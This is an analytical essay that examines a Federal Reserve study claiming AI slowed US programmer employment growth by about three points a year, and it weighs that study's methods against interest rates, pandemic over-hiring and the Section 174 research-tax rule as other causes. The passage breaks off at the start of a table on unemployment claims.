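Suppose the industry began with 10 patty-makers and 10 bun-makers, and the new technique raises sales by 20 percent. The industry now needs 12 bun-makers and 6 patty-makers. Since the number of bun-makers grew by 20 percent, the counterfactual number of patty-makers is 12, and the shortfall is 6 jobs. But without the technique there would have been 10 patty-makers, so it eliminated 4 jobs. The calculation overstates the loss because it treats the growth in sales as something that would have happened anyway.

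For programmers, the error could go in either direction. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms grow, the estimate overstates programming jobs lost to AI. If clients use AI to write their own software and drop their contractors, the contractors' office staff lose their jobs along with the programmers, and the calculation counts an effect of AI as an industry slump. Using data on 16 European countries from 1993 to 2006, Goos and colleagues found that shifts in demand between products reduced the effect of technology on the mix of occupations. Such feedback can be large enough to measure, though it may take more than three years to develop.

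### Ten occupations since 1980

Crane and Soto tested the method on ten occupations, using census data from 1980 to 2012 that the economist David Deming had prepared for a study of social skills. For each occupation, they plotted the actual number of jobs and the counterfactual together and checked whether the gap matched what economists know of the occupation's history.

Four of the charts show negative occupation-specific shocks, for bookkeepers, telephone operators, data-entry keyers and bank tellers. Bookkeepers and telephone operators did routine office work that computers and automatic switching could take over, and employment in both occupations fell far below its counterfactual. Employment of data-entry keyers grew at first, as offices computerized, but fell behind its counterfactual from the 1990s. The economists suggest the cause was the internet and the movement of this work abroad.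 The keyers' industries mostly stayed in the United States, so counterfactual employment held up while actual employment fell.

Sewing-machine operators show the opposite pattern. Their numbers fell steadily, but so did the counterfactual, because imports were shrinking the whole US textile industry. A smaller part of the decline was specific to the operators. Employment of petroleum, mining and geological engineers fell as traditional oil production declined, then recovered when shale oil and gas became profitable, and the counterfactual also fell and recovered. Pharmacists and guards also stayed fairly close to their counterfactuals.

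The last two occupations had positive shocks. Law firms and other employers began employing many more paralegals and legal assistants relative to their other staff. The number of programmers of computer-controlled machine tools, whom the study counts among its programmers, grew even though the growth of their industries would have predicted flat or falling employment.

These cases are reassuring because they show that the method can distinguish a decline in an occupation from a decline in its industry, at least when the decline is severe and lasts for decades. There would be good reason to distrust the method if the counterfactual for sewing-machine operators had kept rising, or if the one for telephone operators had fallen in step with their jobs.

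The cases provide much less evidence about a slowdown of 3 points a year over 39 months. The census samples are larger than those of the household survey, so noise affects them less. The economists also chose the occupations themselves and judged the charts by eye, so it is unclear how often the method shows a shock where none occurred. One could find out by running the programmer regression on several hundred occupations and counting how many show a change of 3 points around an arbitrary date. The result for programmers would look strong if one in twenty did, but not if one in four did.

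The method also cannot identify the cause of a shock. The charts for keyers and telephone operators look much alike, although keyers lost jobs at least partly to workers in other countries and telephone operators lost them to machines. An employer who moved programming work to India after 2022 would produce the same gap as one who bought AI tools.

### The bank tellers

The tellers' chart is the most useful for understanding programmers, because teller employment hardly fell during the period. US banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that the number of machines quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

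Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains how both could happen. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to operate, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply that urban teller jobs fell by only about 7 percent (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), compared with 35 percent if the number of branches had not changed. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

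In Crane and Soto's chart, the counterfactual for tellers climbs steeply while actual employment stays about level. They conclude that tellers suffered a large negative shock, which is correct in the sense of the split, since banks used far fewer tellers relative to their other staff. But the steep line doesn't show what would have happened without cash machines. If the machines helped pay for the new branches, then without them there would have been fewer branches and a lower counterfactual, as with the hamburgers. Deregulation also contributed by allowing banks to open more branches, and Autor warns against treating the tellers as a typical case of automation.

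A negative occupation-specific shock can coexist with steady employment for decades, so growth in programmer employment since 2022 is not evidence against one. But the data behind the test end in 2012, before most of the decline in teller employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, more than a third below the figure for 2010. Any difference in method between the two counts is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Customers have moved to online banking, banks have been closing branches, and the agency expects another 13 percent of teller jobs to disappear by 2035.

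## How the three-point estimate holds up under checks

Crane and Soto reran their regression with a comparison group that AI should barely affect, other definitions of a programmer, and other ways of building the counterfactual. The slowdown appears in most of these versions, but across all industries its size ranges from 1.2 to 4.3 percentage points a year, before any months are left out.

### Workers whom AI barely affects

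The end of the pandemic, or a quirk of the method, might have made employment growth in almost any occupation appear to slow after 2022. To check, the economists ran a placebo test on the fifth of workers whose occupations ranked lowest for Claude use. They built a counterfactual for these workers in the same way and estimated the same change in growth after November 2022, in percentage points a year.

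| Industries | Difference from counterfactual before ChatGPT | Change after (standard error) | Change, without January 2020 to June 2021 | Change, without 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.88 | +0.33 (0.41) | +0.23 | −0.96 |
| Programmer-intensive | −3.00 | −1.44 (0.89) | −1.29 | −2.90 |
| All others | −3.89 | +0.41 (0.41) | +0.30 | −0.86 |

In the main sample, the change in the test is 0.33 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while programmer employment growth slowed by 3.22 points. The Decoder's report that the test "shows no comparable dip" is correct for the main sample.

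The result is less clear without 2022 and 2023. Employment growth for low-exposure workers then slows by 0.96 points across all industries and by 2.90 points in programmer-intensive ones, and both results are statistically significant. Crane and Soto point out that these changes are at most half as large as the matching ones for programmers, but in programmer-intensive industries the change is very close to half (2.90 against 5.94). Up to half of the programmers' slowdown there could therefore have a cause that also affected workers with little use for AI.

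Subtracting the placebo result from the programmers' result gives a rough correction. Across all industries, this leaves a slowdown of about 3.5 points whether or not the regression includes 2022 and 2023. The uncorrected estimate for programmers is larger without those years, at 4.4 points, but the increase seems to reflect something that happened to other workers too. In programmer-intensive industries, the subtraction leaves 2.1 points in the main sample. If the two estimates' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, which is too large to rule out zero.

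The test can't rule out every other explanation. A shortage of money for software projects, for example, would hardly affect the occupations with little Claude use, which are mostly manual or in-person jobs. Well-paid office workers in the same companies who have no use for AI would be a better comparison group, but few of them are left.

The first column of figures implies that before ChatGPT, low-exposure workers were falling behind their own counterfactual by 3.9 percent a year. Over nearly eight years, these workers, who are a fifth of the workforce, would have lost about a quarter of their jobs relative to their colleagues. A loss that large would have been hard to miss. It is much more likely that the counterfactual rises too fast for these workers too, for the same reasons as it does for programmers.

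The low-exposure group's results partly support the three-point estimate. The group's shortfall grew at almost the same rate after ChatGPT as before, which suggests that the error in the counterfactual stayed about the same and largely cancels out of the estimate. The error may not have stayed the same in programmer-intensive industries, where the placebo change is −1.44.

### Changing who counts as a programmer

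The next table shows how the estimate changes when the economists vary one part of the analysis at a time. Figures in italics are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Version | All industries | Programmer-intensive | All others | All industries, without 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −3.22 | −3.56 | −3.02 | −4.43 |
| Group 50 percent smaller | *−1.24* | *+0.38* | *−2.71* | +1.67 |
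| Group 25 percent smaller | −2.83 | *−1.06* | −4.06 | *−1.25* |
| Group 25 percent larger | *−1.90* | −3.02 | *+0.12* | −5.45 |
| Group 100 percent larger | *−1.80* | −3.15 | *+1.32* | −5.12 |
| Without software developers | −4.23 | −4.62 | −4.03 | −6.95 |
| Without contract software firms | −4.30 | −9.13 | −3.02 | −5.30 |
| Programmers included in industry growth | −2.25 | −2.19 | −2.34 | −3.01 |
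| Small industries left separate | −3.68 | −3.70 | −3.72 | −4.67 |
| Industries under 50 respondents merged | −3.13 | −3.47 | −2.95 | −4.24 |
| Older industry codes, data to 2024 | −2.31 | *−1.83* | −2.56 | −4.14 |
| Smoothed population weights | −3.42 | −3.77 | −3.19 | −4.89 |

The estimate is most sensitive to how programmers are defined. Crane and Soto made the group of programmers about 25 percent smaller and larger, then halved and doubled it. With the 25 percent changes, 15 of the 18 estimates they report are still negative, but only nine are statistically significant. When the group is halved or doubled, 12 of 18 are negative.

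The economists call the 25 percent results a "validation of the methodology". They argue that they carefully chose a group large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect, so they wouldn't necessarily expect the result to hold for a different one.

This defense is reasonable for the larger groups. If AI had no effect on the added occupations, such as IT managers and mechanical engineers, the estimate should fall from 3.2 points to about 2.6 with a group a quarter larger, and to about 1.6 with a group twice the size. The actual estimates are 1.9 and 1.8, both within the margin of error of those figures.

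The estimate holds up poorly for the smaller groups. Judging by the paper's ranking of occupations, halving the group leaves software developers, computer programmers (the narrow occupation), and network and database administrators. Software developers make up about three quarters of this half. If AI caused the slowdown, one would expect it to be strongest here, but the estimate falls to 1.2 points. Having fewer respondents doesn't explain the drop, since the standard error is 0.65, about the same as for the full group. Without 2022 and 2023, the change is positive and statistically significant, meaning these workers did better relative to their counterfactual after ChatGPT than before.

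Excluding software developers has the opposite effect, raising the slowdown to 4.2 points. Developers make up 37 percent of the full group, so their own slowdown would be about 1.5 points, based on a weighted average. This is only approximate because the counterfactual changes with the group, but it is fairly close to the 1.2 points for the halved group.

Job titles might explain some of the difference. If a company starts calling its web developers software developers, the smaller group gains workers and the remaining occupations lose them, although nobody has been hired or fired. The full group contains both titles, so its total doesn't change. This is a better argument for the economists' broad definition than the one they make.

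Retitling probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The version described as "25 percent smaller" drops one occupation, computer scientists and web developers, which is in fact a third of the group, and still shows a slowdown of 2.8 points. The estimate falls to 1.2 points only in a version that also drops physicists, other physical scientists, mathematicians, statistical assistants and machine-tool programmers. Together they are 16 percent of the original group, and most of them are in catch-all categories. The household survey switched to new occupation codes in 2020, and Crane and Soto used a conversion to make the earlier and later data comparable. A conversion is most likely to go wrong in catch-all categories, and an error there would distort the pre-ChatGPT growth against which the economists measure the slowdown.

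Employment growth did slow for the broad group of programmers relative to their colleagues, but the evidence that it slowed by 3 points a year for software developers in particular is weak.

### Contract software firms and the industry codes

Leaving out contract software firms, which employ about a third of all programmers, raises the estimate to 4.3 points, so the result does not come from that industry alone.

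In the eleven other programmer-intensive industries, the slowdown is then 9.1 points a year. That would mean programmer employment at drug makers, aircraft makers and software publishers fell about a quarter further behind that of their colleagues in little more than three years than the earlier trend implied. I wouldn't take this estimate literally, because the sample is small. These industries employ only 14 percent of programmers, or about 800,000 people, and each respondent to the household survey now represents about 3,500 people, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The survey therefore covers roughly 230 programmers a month across all eleven industries.

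If the overall slowdown is 3.2 points and the slowdown outside contract firms is 4.3, programmers' employment growth at contract firms must have slowed by only about 1 point relative to their colleagues'. The estimates for programmer-intensive industries alone imply a similar figure, 1.2 points. After the adjustment for industry growth, contract firms therefore seem to be where programmer employment slowed least. The Decoder wrote that the contract sector is "where the slowdown is most pronounced", which may be true of the raw numbers, but the paper doesn't give them for this industry alone.

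Another check deals with a change in how online retailers, which employ many programmers, are classified. Revised official industry codes, which the household survey adopted in 2025, put them in the same categories as ordinary shops. Crane and Soto therefore ended the data in 2024 and used the older codes throughout. The estimate drops to 2.3 points, and in programmer-intensive industries it is no longer significant.

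The regression results don't support the conclusion that much of the slowdown happened in 2025. Relative to the counterfactual, programmer employment after ChatGPT fell by 4.2 percent a year in the main version and by 4.1 percent in the version with the older industry codes. The two versions differ more in the period before ChatGPT, when programmers were falling behind by 1.0 percent a year in the main version and 1.8 percent with the older codes. The smaller estimate therefore seems to come from how the codes group industries, a choice that alone can move the result by almost a percentage point.

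The January population updates have little effect on the estimate. When the economists replaced the official survey weights with a version that Coglianese and colleagues had smoothed to remove the jumps those updates cause, the estimate rose slightly, to 3.4 points.

### The date of the break

All these versions assume that the trend changed in November 2022. Crane and Soto also ran a Bai-Perron test, which searches the data for dates when a trend changes. It found three breaks in the gap between programmer employment and the counterfactual, in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022.

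The March 2020 break clearly reflects the pandemic. The economists could not explain the 2017 break and suggested sampling noise. They thought the June 2022 date probably combined the end of the pandemic with a later change after ChatGPT's release. They considered it possible but unlikely that firms were also reacting to GitHub Copilot. The gap on their chart widens markedly only from mid-2024.

The test therefore doesn't confirm the November date, but it gives little reason to reject it. The 2017 break is more worrying, because if noise can produce a break in a year when nothing in particular happened to programmers, it could also have produced part of the 2022 break.

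### The counterfactual and the payroll survey

The counterfactual's growth in programmer-intensive industries can be compared with the payroll survey, which doesn't depend on workers to name their industry. Crane and Soto give these payroll growth rates, in percent a year:

| Industries in the payroll survey | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
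| All private employers | 1.62 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Information sector | 1.21 | 2.41 | −2.76 |
| Programmer-intensive industries | 3.78 | 4.66 | −1.00 |
| Contract software firms | 3.25 | 3.87 | −1.25 |
| Software publishers | 8.79 | 10.42 | 0.05 |

The paper doesn't state how fast the counterfactual itself grew, but simple arithmetic on its regression tables gives the answer. One table has the growth of programmer employment, the other has its growth relative to the counterfactual, and subtracting the second from the first leaves the growth of the counterfactual. For programmer-intensive industries the results are:

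| Growth in programmer-intensive industries, percent a year | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, main version | 8.5 | 5.8 | −2.7 |
| Counterfactual, programmers included | 6.0 | 1.9 | −4.1 |
| Payroll survey (programmers included) | about 4.1 | −1.0 | about −5.1 |

In the main counterfactual, employment among programmers' colleagues was still growing by 5.8 percent a year after ChatGPT. In the payroll survey, employment in similar industries was shrinking. Differences in how the two figures were constructed could explain some of the gap. The economists used a different survey to choose the payroll industries, so the two groups aren't identical. The counterfactual gives most weight to the industries with the most programmers, while the payroll figure gives most weight to those with the most workers. The payroll survey also leaves out the self-employed.

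Programmers make up a little over a quarter of the workers in these industries, and their employment was roughly flat after ChatGPT. If total employment fell by 1 percent a year, programmers explain little of that decline, and employment of everyone else must have fallen slightly faster than 1 percent a year.

Chaining noisy monthly rates into an index is a more serious problem, and one well known in other fields. Cage et al. found in *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* that a monthly chained Laspeyres index "shows substantial drift". Such an index weights each item's growth by its share in an earlier period, much as the counterfactual does with industries. Similarly, Blume and Stambaugh showed in *Biases in Computed Returns* that errors in daily closing prices had inflated economists' estimates of the extra return on small companies' shares. The extra return was half as large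 when they calculated it for shares bought once and then held.

Random sampling could cause an industry's measured employment to drift upward by roughly 3/n a year, where n is the number of respondents. The relative variance of measured employment due to sampling is about 1/n. Three quarters of the sample carries over to the next month, so about a quarter of that variance is new each month. This makes the measured monthly growth rate too high by about 0.25/n on average, which adds up to 3/n over a year. The drift is therefore about 3 percent a year with 100 respondents and 0.3 percent with 1,000.

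Random sampling can explain a lot of drift in small industries, but very little at contract software firms, which have about 1,200 respondents, some 650 of them not programmers. Their drift from sampling would be about half a percent a year, so sampling alone can't explain a counterfactual that grew by 8.5 percent.

Mistakes in recording people's industries probably add to it. Isenberg, Landivar and Mezey (2013), in *A Comparison of Person Reported Industry to Employer-Reported Industry*, linked workers' answers in another large Census Bureau survey to their employers' records and found that the detailed industry matched in only 61 percent of cases. Some of the mismatches were probably the employers' mistakes, and the data were from 2009, but the household survey asks a similar open-ended question. A programmer who works at a bank through a contractor could reasonably name either company's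 industry. If the answer changes from month to month, both industries appear to grow and shrink even though the programmer's job hasn't changed. A consistent mistake also mixes workers from healthy industries into the figures for software firms, which hides part of a slump.

### What the comparison does to the estimate

The accuracy of the three-point estimate depends on whether the counterfactual slowed by as much as the industries really did. The last two rows of the table above give the fairest comparison because both include programmers. Growth slowed by 4.1 points in the household data and by about 5.1 points in the payroll data, so the household survey seems to have understated the slowdown by about a point.

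Falling response rates may be part of the reason. The percentage of households answering the survey has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years, and the decline sped up during the pandemic, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics page *CPS Response Rates*. Drift is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, so it is a quarter larger with a fifth fewer respondents.

Using the payroll figures instead gives a smaller slowdown for programmers. Growth in programmer employment in these industries fell by 6.25 points. Total payroll growth fell by about 5.1 points, or perhaps 4.5 with programmers excluded. That leaves an occupation-specific slowdown of 1.5 to 2 points, compared with 3.6 in the paper. If the estimate for all other industries stays at 3.0, the average for all programmers is about 2.4 points a year.

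This calculation doesn't refute the published estimate. It combines data on programmers from one survey with data on their colleagues from another, and the household survey may have understated the slump among programmers in software firms for the same reason it understated their colleagues' slump. If so, the correction is too large. The placebo test also shows no sign that the error grew across the whole economy, although its result in programmer-intensive industries, −1.4 points, is about what we would expect if the error had grown there.

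Crane and Soto could settle much of this by recalculating the counterfactual from yearly averages, or by taking industry growth from the payroll survey and using the household survey only to see where programmers work. Until someone does, I'd put the slowdown closer to 2.5 points than to 3.2, and still well above zero. Most of the evidence for a slowdown comes from banks, manufacturers and other employers outside the programmer-intensive industries, where the estimate hardly depends on how badly software firms did. But even there, the slowdown disappears when more workers are counted as programmers.

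### The figure of 500,000 jobs

To show how large a 3-point slowdown is, Crane and Soto converted it into jobs. They started with about 5.8 million programmers in November 2022 and reduced the number by 3 percent a year for three years:

5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.29 million

The difference is about 500,000 jobs. The 5.29 million figure is a step in the calculation, not an estimate of actual employment, which has kept growing.

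The estimated job shortfall is sensitive to the size of the slowdown in growth. A slowdown of 2.4 points a year gives a shortfall of about 400,000 jobs, and the main estimate's 95 percent range of 2.0 to 4.5 points gives 340,000 to 740,000. The formula also slightly understates the shortfall for a given slowdown, because it applies the loss to a fixed 5.8 million jobs, although programmer employment would have kept growing.

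The economists wrote that roughly 500,000 more programming jobs would have existed "in the absence of large-scale LLM use", but they explicitly declined to say that AI had eliminated that many jobs from the economy. They noted that a crude conversion of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results for young workers gives a similar total of 475,000, though this may well be a coincidence.

One of their reasons is that people who would have become programmers mostly found other work, so the data shouldn't show half a million extra unemployed programmers. Some of those who did may have ended up in jobs that suit them less well. But AI may also be changing other occupations, so that a manager, for example, now uses programming skills the job didn't require before. The study would then count programming work that had moved to another job title as a loss.

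Because the study covers one occupation, the calculation also can't measure effects on the rest of the economy. If AI makes workers more productive, prices can fall and employers may want more labor overall. In standard economic models, the average worker gains from this, even though those who lose their jobs may earn less for years.

The figure also doesn't show that AI is already doing the work of 500,000 people. Hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to replace some of its programmers soon may stop hiring and wait. Employment growth would then slow before productivity improved, and it could recover if the company turned out to be wrong.

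AI companies also hire programmers, which would hide some of the losses elsewhere. Crane and Soto estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, many of them not programmers. Multiplying that number by six to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at Meta, Microsoft and other companies would still give less than 2 percent of US programmers.

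## Interest rates, pandemic hiring and tax law as other causes

The three-point estimate includes the effect of any shock that hit programmers at every employer and mostly left other workers unaffected, whether or not AI caused it. Higher interest rates could be one such shock, because a company pays developers now to build software that earns the money back over several years. When rates rise, a bank may put off its new mobile app but still need the same tellers and loan officers. A tax on software development would have a similar effect.

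Crane and Soto acknowledge this weakness and single out one tax rule from 2022 as a possible shock to programmers in particular. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March of that year, people went back to spending money outside the home, and falling cryptocurrency prices contributed to the collapse of the exchange FTX in the same month that ChatGPT came out. Crane and Soto did not try to estimate how much each of these changes affected programmer employment.

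### Interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make the most detailed case for interest rates as a cause. They analyzed 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out more than six months after that peak. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

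Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

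They also doubt that companies could have replaced people with AI so quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline in the employment of young software engineers and customer service workers, but almost half of it had happened by June 2023. The business version of ChatGPT, with its privacy guarantees, came out only that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large businesses even planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

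This argument is weaker for programmers than for most occupations, because a programmer can start using a coding assistant on the day it comes out. A customer service department, by contrast, has to connect a chatbot to its records before the chatbot can replace anyone.

They also argue that a general hiring freeze can look like a loss of junior jobs in particular. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without firing anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, while the older groups stay about the same size. This is a problem for studies of young workers, but not for the Fed study, which uses the total number of programmers of all ages.

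Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Both sides rely on a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which the Google economists cite as evidence that monetary policy hits workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Using data obtained from its authors, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but involves little work that a language model could do. They also split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates. In both halves, employment of young workers fell more in the most AI-exposed occupations than in the average one.

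The reply makes interest rates a less likely explanation for AI-exposed occupations in general. It doesn't rule them out for programmers, who could be sensitive to rates even if most exposed occupations aren't. The sensitivity data use broader occupational categories than the exposure scores, and they don't distinguish workers by age, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge.

They also concede that, when they compare workers within the same firm and month to remove firm-wide effects, the decline among young exposed workers becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to causes other than AI. The within-firm decline has since grown from 13 percent in data up to July 2025 to about 16 percent by October.

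Other studies of job advertisements tend to support the Google economists. A ProMarket article used Swedish advertisements to separate the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT, because Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. It reports little evidence of a ChatGPT effect. But Sweden began raising rates only a month after the US, so this is hardly an independent test of the timing. In May 2026, researchers writing for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics also found little sign of a distinct AI-driven decline in US advertisements.

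Programmers also fell behind their colleagues at banks and other employers outside the software business, so a shortage of money at software firms can't be the whole explanation. Interest rates could still be the cause there if they made software projects less attractive than other spending, but none of these studies tests that.

### Pandemic hiring

Online businesses hired heavily during the pandemic and then found that some of the extra demand was temporary. Crane and Soto checked whether this could explain the slump in programmer-intensive industries. For each industry in the payroll survey, they plotted average growth from 2020 to July 2025 against average growth from 2016 to 2019, and fitted a line through the points. Industries that had grown quickly before the pandemic generally kept growing quickly, though slightly less so. The programmer-intensive industries, taken together, were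 right on the line.

Employment in these industries has therefore grown since 2020 about as much as their earlier growth would suggest. The boom and the contraction roughly cancelled out, as they would if companies had over-hired and then corrected. So AI isn't needed to explain why these industries stopped growing after 2022, at least up to mid-2025. The two economists add that this will no longer be true if growth stays sluggish.

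But a correction at software firms doesn't explain why programmers fell behind their colleagues. Over-hiring would explain that only if employers had over-hired programmers in particular, and the evidence for that is weak. Some employers surely hired too many, but by late 2022 the total number of programmers had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend.

A correction for pandemic over-hiring should also come to an end, so if it were the main cause, programmer employment should have been falling behind the counterfactual more slowly by 2024. Instead, the regressions that leave out 2022 and 2023 estimate that it fell behind faster, by about 5.3 percent a year from January 2024, compared with 4.2 percent a year over the whole period since November 2022. Both figures are probably too high because the counterfactual seems to rise too fast, and the first rests on only 25 months of data.

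### The tax on software development

For decades, US companies could deduct the cost of research and development from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A 2017 tax law ended this starting in 2022, mainly to offset the cost of its tax cuts. Companies then had to spread the deduction for domestic research over six years, with 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the last. The rule, in Section 174 of the tax code, also covered software developers' salaries.

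The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a small software company that takes in $1 million a year and spends all of it on five engineers. The company makes no profit, but in the first year it can deduct only $100,000 of the engineers' pay, so the tax authorities treat the other $900,000 as profit. The table continues the example with the 21 percent corporate tax rate, assuming revenue and pay stay the same.

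| Year under the rule | Deduction for engineers' pay | Taxable profit | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A company in this position might well have to lay off an engineer to pay the first tax bill. Quartz reported that the rule had helped cause mass layoffs in tech.

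The rule cost companies with spare cash much less, because they got the deductions eventually. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, calculate the effect for a company that spends $304 million on research, the average in their sample. Its first-year tax saving drops from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, but the present value of its savings over six years is $53.0 million. The lasting loss is therefore $10.8 million, which raises the cost of research by about 3.6 percent, while the first-year cash shortfall is about 19 percent of research spending.

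Cowx and colleagues measured how companies responded by comparing those with different accounting years. The rule applied to companies whose year ended in December 2022 but not yet to those with years ending in September, October or November. Research spending at the affected companies fell by about 4.5 percent relative to the sample average. The decline was 11.6 percent at the most research-intensive companies, a total of $18.0 billion in the first year. Companies short of money cut research, while others mostly kept it up and reduced share buybacks and capital investment instead.

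The two groups' accounting years differ by up to three months, so another event in late 2022 could have affected the comparison. Rising interest rates would also have hurt companies that were short of money. But purely domestic companies, which the tax rule affected most, also made larger cuts, and interest rates explain that less easily.

According to Crane and Soto, Du and Li (2025) used a broader sample and a longer period, and instead found no fall in companies' internal research and a rise in external research. Both results could be right if companies cut research spending when the first tax bills arrived and raised it again later. Neither study measured programmer jobs, and research spending also includes items such as drug trials and laboratory equipment.

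The rule's effect was probably too small to explain most of the slowdown. If every employer had cut its programmers by 4.5 percent, the loss would have been about 260,000 jobs, or about half of the 500,000 in the Fed study's rough calculation. That assumption probably overstates the loss, because many programmers maintain existing systems and some work for governments or universities.

Forecasts by the rule's opponents were lower still. ITIF's *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021) predicted a direct loss of 48,000 jobs after ten years. EY (2019), in an analysis for an industry coalition, put the number at 67,700 in each of the first five years and 169,400 after that. Both forecasts covered research jobs of all kinds.

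The timing of the tax change also doesn't fit a gap that widened in 2024. In the example above, the tax bill falls by almost half between the first year and the third. For established companies, the largest effect had passed by 2024, though new and fast-growing companies would have been affected for longer.

Crane and Soto find it encouraging that the slowdown also appears outside the programmer-intensive industries, where they expect the rule to have mattered less, but this is only partly convincing. A bank's overall tax bill depends much less on its developers than a software firm's does, so the rule was unlikely to make the bank run out of cash. But it raised the cost of each additional developer by about the same 3.6 percent at both. A better test would look at programmers in government agencies and non-profit organizations, which generally don't pay corporate income tax. If their employment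 slowed just as much relative to their colleagues', the tax rule could hardly be the cause.

Congress reversed the rule for domestic research in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Companies can again deduct this research immediately, but they must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years (Ashraf and Cole, *The Hidden Costs of Foreign R&D Amortization*). In *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring* (2025), LeadDev predicted that the change would improve developers' job prospects. Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) reported record developer employment in March 2026. That fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because developer employment was already growing under the old rule. The Fed study's data cover only about six months after the reversal, which is too short a period to show whether programmers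 have begun to catch up with their colleagues.

### When the slowdown began

The dates of these events are close together, and different measures of programmers' fortunes turned at different times.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | The tax rule on research spending takes effect |
| March 2022 | The Fed begins raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations peak |
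| June 2022 | Break in the trend of programmer employment relative to the counterfactual |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early 2024 | Decline among young exposed workers becomes noticeable within firms |
| Mid-2024 | The gap between programmer employment and the counterfactual widens markedly |
| September 2024 | The Fed begins cutting interest rates |
| July 2025 | Congress restores the immediate deduction for domestic research |

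Crane and Soto consider the mid-2024 date plausible for an effect of AI, because most firms would have waited to see how the models developed before changing their hiring. The formal test's date of June 2022 is harder to reconcile with AI, unless the test merged two changes, as Crane and Soto suspect.

The June date could also be correct. By then interest rates had been rising for three months and the tax rule had applied for almost half a year. If the June date is correct, something other than AI began to hold back programmer employment in the first half of 2022, and AI at most added to the effect later.

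Employers might also have stopped hiring early because they expected AI to improve, but that can't easily explain a change that began before most managers had heard of ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also cites an experiment that provides some evidence against this explanation. When researchers showed employers what AI could do, the employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans to match.

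The public release of GitHub Copilot could hardly have caused the break in June 2022, because Frank and colleagues date the release to that same month and a new tool would need time to affect national employment. The October 2021 date in the Fed study refers to an earlier release.

The 2024 date was judged by eye from a chart, but it is supported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a similar date in payroll records using a different method. It also fits AI better than it fits the other causes, because the tax burden was easing by then and interest rates were about to fall.

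The timing of job advertisements is one good objection to attributing the employment gap that opened in 2024 to AI. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, and have been mostly flat since 2024. If employers had turned away from programmers in 2024 because of AI, advertisements would probably have fallen again that year. Employment reacts more slowly than advertising, because a company that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave. The gap could therefore be partly a delayed result of hiring decisions from 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising and AI tools were much weaker.

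### Unemployment claims before and after ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues, whose latest version is from October 2026, studied timing with records of people claiming unemployment insurance. The records run monthly from January 2015 to October 2025 and cover 22 broad occupational groups in every state. For each group, state and month, they calculated an "unemployment risk":

p = 4U / (4U + E)

U is the number of people claiming benefits in one week of the month, and E is the number employed. Multiplying U by four converts the weekly count to a monthly one. Since most people claim for several weeks, this counts many of them more than once and makes the levels too high, but it has little effect on percentage changes. The table gives average risk for some of the groups, and its last column compares 2023–25 with the years before the pandemic.

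| Occupational group | 2015–19 (percent) | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | +87% | +19% |
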